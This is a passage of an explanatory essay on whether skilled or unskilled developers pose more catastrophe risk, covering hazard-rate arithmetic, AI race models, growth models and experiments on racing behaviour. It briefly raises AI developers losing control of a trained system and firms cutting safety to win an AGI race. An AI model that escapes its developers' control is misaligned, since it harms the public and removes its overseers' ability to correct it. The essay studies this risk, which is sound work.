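# Developer competence as a risk factor for dangerous technologies

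## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Some technologies can cause a disaster while people are still developing them. A laboratory studying dangerous viruses can infect its staff and, through them, a city. A nuclear program can lose control of a reactor or a warhead, and a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) may one day lose control of a system it has trained. The odds of a disaster depend partly on the organization doing the work. Most people would expect a skilled organization to be safer because it follows procedures, notices trouble early and repairs what it breaks.

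But a skilled developer also gets further. A laboratory that cannot grow a virus cannot spill it, and a state that never manages to enrich uranium will never have a warhead to mishandle. A skilled developer makes fewer mistakes at each step but sooner reaches the steps where a mistake could be catastrophic, which an unskilled developer may never reach. It is not obvious which of the two a government should worry about more, or whether teaching a weak program to work better makes the world safer.

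### What "competence" covers

People who call a developer competent may be referring to its speed, error rate, ceiling or caution. Speed is the number of steps of work it completes in a year. Error rate is the number of serious mistakes it makes per unit of work, such as a step, an experiment, a software release or a mile of driving. Ceiling is the highest capability it could ever reach with the people, money and equipment it can get. Caution is how much speed or performance it will give up for safety.

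Developer competence is an organization's ability to do what it sets out to do, including how fast it works, how often it makes mistakes and how difficult a task it can manage. It does not include caution, which depends on will and incentives. A brilliant team may skip a safety test because a rival is close behind, while a conscientious but clumsy team may run the test and misread the result. Any resulting accidents can look identical from outside. Training would help the clumsy team but do little for the brilliant one, which needs an incentive to wait.

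Arguments about dangerous developers often shift between caution and ability. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that cheaper computer hardware would give small AI projects a better chance against large ones. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives his reason: small projects are "less likely to be safety-conscious". This reason concerns caution, and a careless project could still be highly skilled. Race models, in which developers trade safety for speed, are also largely about caution. The common reassurance that reckless firms will also be incompetent assumes that caution and ability go together, which needs separate evidence.

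A developer's speed also does not always determine how far it can get. A slow program may eventually succeed if its backers are patient, and a fast one may run out of money or ideas. The difference between a developer that is slow and one that is stuck matters a great deal.

### Exposure and the hazard rate

Suppose two laboratories each report three accidents in a year. If one ran 300 experiments and the other ran 30, their error rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Judging how well a laboratory works therefore requires knowing its exposure, the amount of hazardous work it did, measured here by the number of experiments. The risk to people living nearby depends on accidents per year, which is the laboratory's speed, in experiments per year, multiplied by its error rate. If a laboratory halves its error rate but doubles its speed, its neighbors face the same risk as before.

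The useful yearly figure for catastrophes is the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses it in an economic model of how technological progress affects the odds of human extinction or equally permanent ruin. The model adds up the hazard rate over all future time to get cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X). A hazard rate of 1% a year for 20 years gives an X of 0.2 and a survival probability of about 82%. Over 200 years, X is 2 and survival falls to about 14%. If the hazard rate never declines, X grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. Long-run survival requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero quickly enough for X to stay finite.

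### A fast developer and a slow one

An invented example shows how these quantities interact. Its numbers illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing about any real organization.

Two developers work through the same sequence of steps. The fast developer takes 10 steps a year and makes 1 serious error per 100 steps, while the slow developer takes 2 steps a year and makes 4 serious errors per 100. Up to step 20, a serious error does limited damage. After step 20, a serious error is a "dangerous error", meaning that it can be catastrophic but won't necessarily be.

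In ten years the fast developer takes 100 steps, 80 of them beyond step 20, and can expect 0.8 dangerous errors. The slow developer takes only 20 steps and can expect none. It is clumsy enough to expect 0.8 serious errors over the decade, but they all occur in the first 20 steps, where an error can do only limited damage.

The fast developer still looks worse over a longer period. Once both developers are past step 20, the fast one makes 0.1 dangerous errors a year and the slow one 0.08. This is because the fast developer takes five times as many steps, while its risk of a dangerous error per step is a quarter of the slow developer's.

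Now suppose the technology matures at step 60, when errors can no longer be catastrophic. Each developer has to take 40 dangerous steps to get there. The fast developer makes 0.4 dangerous errors on average and reaches step 60 in 6 years, while the slow one makes 1.6 and takes 30 years. By year 15, ten steps into the dangerous period, the slow developer's expected number of dangerous errors already equals the fast one's total.

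The developers are the same in both comparisons, but one comparison holds the time fixed and the other holds the work fixed. People who say that skilled developers are the real danger are usually thinking of the next ten years, while people who fear incompetent ones are usually thinking of the whole course of development. The fixed period is the right frame if the slow developer will give up around step 20, or if something outside will change the situation within the decade. If the slow developer is going to continue, its harmless decade only delays the danger.

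### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

The dangerous errors in the example all come from taking steps, but other dangers persist even when no one takes any. A store of live pathogens, for instance, can leak or attract thieves whether or not anyone is doing new work with it.

Bostrom seems to have been the first to distinguish state risk from step risk, according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, though some mentions of the distinction predate *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because it has another year in which to do so. Step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and it generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Toby Ord calls it transition risk in *The Precipice*, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes, and his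 term is clearer where "step" already means a unit of work.

If any developer between steps 20 and 60 also faces a state risk of 1% a year, the fast developer is exposed to it for 4 years and the slow one for 20. The chance of catastrophe from this source alone is about 4% for the fast developer and 18% for the slow one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner get the same effect for a whole civilization by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of over years. Each level contributes its hazard rate divided by the speed of progress through it. In the example, the 40 steps at 1% a year add up to 0.04 for the fast developer, who takes 10 steps a year, and 0.20 for the slow one, who takes 2.

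The worst outcome is to stall partway through the dangerous stretch. A developer that stalls permanently at step 19 never faces the 1% risk, but one that stalls at step 30 faces it every year, and its chance of catastrophe over a century is 63%. So a low ceiling protects only if it lies below the dangerous stretch. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) similarly argue that once any risky technology exists, a whole society is no longer safe standing still, and that the rate of growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero.

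Moving faster can increase transition risk. Leaving aside policies that reduce it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as proportional to A^α × Ȧ^ζ, where A is the level of technology and Ȧ the speed at which it rises. Dividing by Ȧ gives the risk per step, in which speed has the exponent ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed cancels out, and going faster only brings the same risk forward. If ζ is 2, a developer that goes five times as fast makes each of its steps five times as risky. The 2025 version, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, gives the condition for speed to add risk as a hazard rate "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which means roughly that doubling the pace more than doubles the yearly risk. The other exponent, α, determines whether advanced steps are riskier than early ones.

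Whenever ζ is above zero, stopping development completely minimizes transition risk, because the developer never reaches the later levels. A developer that merely slows down still passes through every level, and its pace determines only how much risk it runs at each one.

Arriving early can also add risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying AI leaves more time to work out how to make it safe, but adds state risk in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an extreme case in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology grows. Raising growth from slightly slower than linear to slightly faster is then enough to take long-run survival from possible to impossible. The worked example shows the effect on a smaller scale. Suppose outside safeguards halve, every ten years, the chance that a dangerous error becomes a catastrophe.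 Weighted by that chance, the errors on the way to step 60 total about 0.30 for the fast developer and 0.43 for the slow one, so most of the fast developer's advantage has gone. If the safeguards halve the chance every five years, the totals are 0.23 and 0.14, and the slow developer is safer.

Caution also matters here, because a developer can choose its pace. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky heart surgery. The patient faces a small daily risk that accumulates and a much larger one on the operating table, and the best timing depends partly on whether a more skillful surgeon may soon be available. Bostrom summarizes a model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard. In Bostrom's own models, it is often best to move quickly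 until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, since safety work should go fastest once there is a real system to study. He counts only the interests of people now alive, for whom the background hazard includes ordinary death from age and disease. That makes waiting look far worse than it would to someone concerned only with the survival of civilization.

The fast developer in the example faces a similar choice. Suppose that after step 20 it can halve its error rate by working at half speed. Slowing down would cut the expected number of dangerous errors from 0.4 to 0.2, but it would also lengthen the dangerous stretch from 4 years to 8, adding about 4 percentage points of state risk. With the developer's ability unchanged, slowing down would lower total risk if more than one in five dangerous errors would turn into a catastrophe, and raise it if only one in ten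 would.

### When results travel

The slow developer was harmless for ten years because it had to complete every step itself. Capabilities also spread from their developers to others through sale, publication, copying or theft, and this diffusion can remove the protection that the delay provided.

Suppose the fast developer reaches step 20 at the end of year 2, and the slow one, then at step 4, receives everything the fast one has learned. The slow developer continues from step 20 with its old habits. In the remaining 8 years it takes 16 steps, all of them dangerous, and expects 0.64 dangerous errors where it had expected none. It also takes on 8 years of state risk, or about 8%. If errors stop being dangerous at step 60, the fast developer expects only 0.4 dangerous errors over the decade, so the slow developer is now the more dangerous of the two over that period.

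| Case | Fast developer | Slow developer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors in ten years, if the danger never ends | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dangerous errors on the way to step 60 | 0.4 in 6 years | 1.6 in 30 years |
| Chance of catastrophe from state risk, steps 20 to 60 | 4% | 18% |
| Dangerous errors in ten years, if results pass on in year 2 and the danger ends at step 60 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The effect of diffusion depends largely on what the slow developer receives. If it receives the finished technology of step 60 with its safeguards in place, it skips the dangerous stretch. If it receives a recipe, it may use it badly or not at all, because it may lack tacit knowledge, the skill of people and teams that nobody can fully write down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a kind of diffusion that would get around this obstacle, in which AI systems able to do the work of hackers and virologists spread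 widely and make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They are concerned more with deliberate harm than with error, but in both cases people reach a dangerous capability they could not have built.

### What the evidence has to settle

The arithmetic gives no general verdict on skill, because the answer changes with facts about real organizations. Four of these matter most.

One question is whether speed and error rate go together. In the example, the fast developer was also the more accurate one, as it would be if good management and good people improved everything at once. But haste may cause mistakes. If the fast developer had the slow one's error rate, it would be expected to make 3.2 dangerous errors in ten years, and its only advantage in reaching step 60 would be the shorter time. In any case, a developer five times as fast must make one-fifth as many errors per step just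 to have the same number of accidents a year.

The risk also depends on whether unskilled developers reach the danger zone at all. For the slow developer, this is the difference between 1.6 dangerous errors and none, which is larger than the reduction any plausible improvement in its working habits would bring. The answer depends on how far such developers can eventually get, and observers can easily mistake a late program for a failed one.

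The comparison can also depend on whether the worst possible error grows with capability. The example treats all dangerous errors as equally harmful. Suppose instead that the harm an error can do rises by one unit with each step past 20, and that the danger never ends. Of the fast developer's 80 dangerous steps in ten years, the last 40 would bring half the expected errors but three-quarters of the expected harm. This makes the fast developer look much worse over a fixed period, but it doesn't change the comparison over a fixed path, because both developers pass through the same steps.

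The last is whether capability diffuses, how soon, and how much skill and safety practice spread with it. Where capability diffuses quickly, part of the danger from a careless laggard (a developer behind the leader) results from the leader's speed. Counting only the leader's own accidents would then make the leader look safer than it is.

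## Formal models of speed, skill and corner-cutting

Economists and political scientists have built models in which developers race for a dangerous technology and choose how careful to be. Most of these models include a safety-performance tradeoff, in which developers must give up some speed or power to gain safety, and vice versa. The models can show what a strong or weak developer would have reason to do under stated assumptions, but not how often real organizations make mistakes. Their conclusions differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about the effects of skill.

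### A race in which skill buys only speed

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random from 0 to µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

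A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is large, the gaps in ability between teams are usually wide, so dropping every precaution, which adds only one point to a team's score, rarely changes the winner.

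Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own. In the first case, no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses total safety. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, safety and the risk of disaster are both 1/2. At µ = 2, both teams choose total safety and the risk is zero.

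If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', equilibrium safety becomes x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams with full enmity this is x/2, so any team with a capability below 2 takes some risk, and the weakest team takes the most. A capable team will probably win anyway, so cutting corners would mostly endanger victories it already had. A weak team gives up little by dropping precautions, because they matter only for the winner and it will probably lose.

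This recklessness seldom affects the outcome, because the most capable team always wins in this equilibrium, and the winner is careless only when every team is weak. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2µ/3, which gives an average safety of 1/3 at µ = 1 and 2/3 at µ = 2. The risks of disaster are therefore 2/3 and 1/3, respectively.

If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses safety s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. It chooses this level because the second team then no longer gains by cutting its own safety to compete. The average lead between two teams is µ/3, so at µ = 1 the risk is again 2/3. At µ = 2 the average lead is 2/3, but some leads are longer than 1 and the excess adds no safety. The risk is therefore 5/12, higher than the 1/3 obtained from the average lead alone.

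The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with full enmity:

| Importance of ability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/12 | 11/48 |

At µ = 4, the risk of disaster is almost three times as high when the teams' capabilities are public as when they are private. A disaster requires both teams to be weak if capabilities are private, but only requires them to be close in capability if capabilities are public. Close matches are more common, and they can occur between two excellent teams as well as two poor ones.

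Adding teams can raise or lower the risk. Under private information with µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 2/3 to 5/6. With µ = 10, the same change lowers it from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

In this model, skill makes a team faster but doesn't reduce its risk of disaster at a given level of precaution. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, defines capability as how quickly a firm can develop the technology "in the absence of safety precautions". A winner that chooses s = 1/2 causes a disaster half the time, whether its capability is 0.9 or 0.1. Under private information, a skilled team is safer only because its speed lets it take more precautions and still compete.

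The model also leaves out the main protection that incompetence might offer, which is that a team may be too unskilled to build the dangerous technology at all. In the model, some team always wins the race, however low the teams' capabilities. This assumption biases the model towards showing unskilled developers as dangerous.

### The close laggard

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give knowledge a larger role. They model two rival states that can each deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that knows more can deploy more powerful versions and can deploy any given version more safely. Either state's attempt can cause a disaster that harms both.

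A laggard that is far behind stays out of the race, because cutting corners would risk disaster and still give it little chance of winning. A laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader also stays out, because it can live with losing. A highly hostile laggard that is close behind has a real chance of winning and a strong motive to try, so it will gamble with technology it does not yet understand.

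Helping a lagging developer catch up can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. If the laggard was not using the technology, it starts to once it catches up, which adds to the danger. If it was already using the technology and taking large risks, it becomes more careful as it catches up, and the shared risk falls. In a hostile race, developers of middling skill pose the greatest danger.

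In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the weakest team takes the fewest precautions, at least when capabilities are private. This team loses nothing by being careless, since only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a weak state can bring disaster on itself by trying to develop the technology, which gives it a reason not to try.

Knowledge that makes a technology safer may also tempt developers to do more with it, which economists call risk compensation. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer can deploy a modest version of a technology with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful version with a 30% chance, and considers 30% too high. Researchers then reduce the powerful version's risk to 15%, and the developer switches to it. The developer now runs three times the original risk, although neither version has become more dangerous. If the researchers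 had reduced the powerful version's risk to 3%, the switch would have lowered the overall risk from 5%.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this problem arises in races where the competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Risk compensation then weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. A developer that already uses the most dangerous version cannot switch to a riskier one, so it is more likely to keep the safety benefit. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive model of the safety-performance tradeoff, risk compensation can occur without competition, but competition often increases it.

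A developer's low error rate on its current work is weak evidence that it will be safe, since the low rate may lead it to attempt something harder. This effect reduces the safety advantage of skill but does not cancel it in general, because the size of the effect depends on how close the developer already was to attempting the harder work.

### Luck, and tests by the losing side

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the competitor with the better score always wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes the model by adding luck. Two states again have scores k equal to capability minus safety, and state i beats state j with probability e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)), where e is here the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time at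 m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. As m approaches infinity, the effect of luck disappears and the model becomes the same as the original.

The weaker and less careful side sometimes wins by luck, which by itself raises the risk. But luck also makes corner-cutting less rewarding, because a slightly higher score no longer guarantees victory. The second effect is usually larger, so decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In one numerical case, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer below that.

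Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily on a secret program. This sequence fits a model in which states become less careful as they better understand how effort leads to success. But the United States had entered the war by then, which could by itself explain the haste and secrecy.

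Their example from the missile race is a country that misjudged its own position. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. A developer's behavior in these models depends on where it thinks it stands, so a strong developer that wrongly believes it is behind can act like a laggard. However, the missile counts only show how fast the United States built, not how many precautions the builders skipped.

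The extension that matters most for unskilled developers counts the loser's precautions as well as the winner's. A race often consists of many tests, and a program that finishes second may have run plenty of dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's precautions and 1 − γ on the loser's. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, whatever the states know about each other.

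The two-team case from before shows why. With full enmity (µ = 1), no information, no luck, and equal weight on both sides' precautions, a state that cuts its safety by ε still gains εs through its better chance of winning. Its expected loss from the extra risk used to be ε/2, which is ε times its even chance of winning. That loss is now ε/4, because its own precautions make up only half of overall safety and it gets nothing if it loses the race, whether or not there is a disaster. Each state still bears all the lost speed from its precautions but shares the benefit with an enemy, so equilibrium safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the risk of disaster rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

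This version is the least favorable to unskilled developers because it counts tests by both sides. When capabilities are private, the weaker side takes fewer precautions, and in this version its carelessness adds to the danger even when it loses. Counting both sides' tests suits technologies such as dangerous pathogens, where any laboratory's experiment can go wrong, but not technologies where only the finished product can do serious harm.

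### More resources for each firm

The race models discussed so far compare developers of different ability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the effect of giving every developer more resources. Firms in their model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to bring doom when it arrives.

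Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to benefit from AGI, and extra resources lower the risk. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, and extra resources raise the risk.

A firm may race even when it expects a loss. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches: a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model, based on the timing of investments. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite a negative expected return. The region widens as the potential catastrophe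 gets worse, so fear of disaster alone does not stop firms from racing.

The effect of extra resources on risk changes sign because of how firms divide those resources. When there are few firms, UChicago Harris reports, each may have room to spend more on safety as well as capability. Safety spending lowers risk in the model, so for risk to rise in a crowded race, the extra resources must go disproportionately into speed.

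Skill might have the same effect as a bigger budget if it lets each engineer or computer accomplish more. Skilled developers would then be safer when few firms compete and more dangerous when many do. This result holds only if a firm can move its resources freely between safety and making systems more powerful. It would not apply to a firm skilled only at making systems more powerful, because the firm could not use that skill to improve safety.

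Even when there are few firms, better resources make AGI arrive sooner. They could reduce the chance that AGI ends in doom when it arrives but still raise the chance of doom within the next ten years. Someone who judges developers by the risk over a fixed period could therefore prefer poorly equipped firms.

### Why faster growth can be safer

In the race models, the danger comes mainly from attempts to build or deploy the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study danger that builds up over time, so a faster developer faces less of it at each level of technology. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they say growth can reduce risk indirectly by bringing safety technologies sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The second effect is a "Kuznets curve", in which a problem such as pollution first worsens and then improves as a country gets richer.

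The equations in the 2024 version show how the curve can arise even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. The level of technology, A, sets the most a society could consume. The society consumes a fraction x of that and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky methods of production. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1. If x stays the same, the hazard rate rises with technology. But if A rises and x falls by the same proportion, the hazard rate falls.

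If α = 1 and β = 2, and technology improves 16-fold while society cuts x to one-eighth of its old level, consumption doubles and the hazard rate falls to a quarter. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that even a planner who cares little about the distant future would choose to make sacrifices of this kind if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people get richer.

Faster growth then brings the safer period closer. Suppose society keeps to the pattern in the example, so the hazard rate falls to a quarter of its level whenever technology improves 16-fold. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1% a year and technology grows 2% a year, cumulative risk over all future time is 0.1 and the probability of survival is about 90%. If technology grows 4% a year, cumulative risk is 0.05 and the probability of survival is about 95%.

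The convex hazard described earlier can reverse this, because faster growth makes each step riskier while reducing the time spent in danger. In the passage that 2PM reproduces, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate may in that case be finite.

Extending the earlier example gives such a rate. Suppose the 40 dangerous steps still carry a state risk of 1% a year, plus a transition risk that is 1% a year at 10 steps a year and quadruples whenever speed doubles. At v steps a year, the risk per step is 0.01/v + 0.0001v. Cumulative risk over the 40 steps is lowest at 10 steps a year, where it is 0.08. It is 0.10 at 5 or 20 steps a year and 0.21 at 2 steps a year.

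The safest speed also depends on how well the developer works, and speed is dangerous mainly when the developer's accuracy does not keep up with it. If an organization could cut its transition risk by three-quarters at every speed, its safest speed would double from 10 to 20 steps a year. A clumsier organization, with four times the original transition risk, would be safest at 5 steps a year.

The growth models generally count in favor of skilled developers, but they describe a society in which all technologies advance together. A single excellent laboratory speeds up its own field without making everyone richer or speeding up the safeguards that others build. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that promoting vaccines while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research.

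*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models safety progress separately from capability progress. The hazard rate is (h + k × speed) × e^(−S), where h is the state hazard, k is the hazard of each new step, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k depend on the level of capability. A lab that takes a month longer to reach a given level is exposed to the state hazard for an extra month, but it also gains a month of safety research, which reduces all later hazards by about 8% in Gan's calibration. Whether delay is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger. If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down may only add exposure.

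In Gan's main scenario, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power to devote to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly and the benefit would be much smaller. The 75% is an input Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the danger.

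The labs in Gan's model are all equally skilled, but his equations show why it helps to know what a lab is good at. A lab could be outstanding at capability research and poor at safety research. Talent for capability research shortens the time available for learning about safety, while talent for safety research increases how much the lab learns each month.

Diffusion is surprisingly beneficial in this model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that actual releases come late, omit private research and also reach foreign rivals. The result also assumes that the labs receiving the findings are as careful as those that made them. In the earlier example, diffusion did harm because the recipient kept its old habits.

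### When a leader would pause for a follower

In 2026, executives of American AI companies called for slower development. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when competing firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

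Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which the follower always races and the leader may hold back. The leader chooses how far to run ahead, then pauses until either the safety threshold or the follower catches up. Once both firms are level with the threshold, they advance at speed g and face no risk.

In the simplest case, the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up this joint restraint, because either would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, both firms racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are hazard rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that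 keep pace with safety then give up less growth.

In the middle range, the leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one numerical example, the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the follower will also slow down once it catches up, the leader slows down and lasting safety follows. If the follower will keep racing regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 from racing at once, so it races. A leader already far above the threshold also keeps racing, because during a long wait it would lose growth and remain exposed to disaster.

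Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a product, the firm can build a lead before they respond. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop, where the danger comes entirely from development. When firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that expects to hear promptly when its rival stops may wait for the rival to stop first.

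Fudenberg and Koh assume that danger comes from how powerful a system is, so only the more advanced firm creates it. In their model, a follower below the safety threshold cannot cause a disaster, however clumsily it races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that deploys too early can ruin both sides. Which model is more realistic depends on whether the harm comes from a system's power or from its makers' poor understanding of it.

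An unskilled follower can still affect how cautious the leader is. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives both firms the same top speed, so a follower can always catch a leader that holds back. If the follower's top speed is instead below g and it always works at that speed, it never catches up, and so never reaches the point at which it would slow down in return. With a constant hazard rate, the leader's payoffs from racing and from keeping pace with safety then cross only at the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α. In the example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, two equally fast firms could both hold back at a hazard rate of 0.75, but a leader whose rival is this slow would race.

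## Experiments on competition, management and inspection

The formal models rest on assumptions about how developers respond to a rival and how skill affects their work. Experiments have tested some of these assumptions. One studied caution by having volunteers race each other for money and choose how much risk to take. In another, consultants tried to make Indian textile mills more competent. Studies of randomly chosen safety inspections at ordinary workplaces in the United States examined whether outside scrutiny makes a firm safer, and at what cost.

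### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and told each to act as a company racing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

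Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 players in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices was about 56% at both maximum risk levels.

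The payoffs help explain this. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a single Unsafe move adds only 10 percentage points of risk, but against a rival who always plays Safe, it breaks the tie and raises the prize from 50 units to 100.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% level after seeing how people played. The Unsafe share at that level was 64%, and its difference from the other two levels is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they recruited the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of participants at the 10% level, compared with 23% at the 60% level and 43% at the 90% level. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk.

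After both predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had. In the fullest regressions, the coefficient on the rival's last move is about 0.6, so for a player who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had just played Unsafe. Some of this may reflect pairs that were more reckless than others throughout. When the regression gives each pair its own baseline, as the preregistered version does, the coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

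The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often in one full regression (p = 0.048), but this association was not significant in another, which leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate has the opposite sign. In the simpler regressions, which average over these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han say that the results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

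Even a firm result about race position would be weak evidence about skill. Both players had the same two moves, so a player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, not by being more able. In the model of the close laggard, by contrast, the laggard is behind because it understands the technology less well. An experiment on skill could give one player longer steps, or a lower chance of a setback for the same move, and then measure which player took more risks.

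### Better management in Indian textile mills

The worked example at the start assumed that the faster developer was also more accurate. Comparisons of software firms can show whether speed and reliability go together, but not whether better management causes both. A field experiment near Mumbai comes closer to testing causation, because researchers improved the management of some firms but not others.

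In *Does Management Matter?*, an early draft of the study, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) report offering free consulting to 66 cotton-weaving companies in two towns. Of these, 34 were interested and 17 agreed to give up a day a week of senior managers' time. The volunteers had about the same assets and management scores as the rest.

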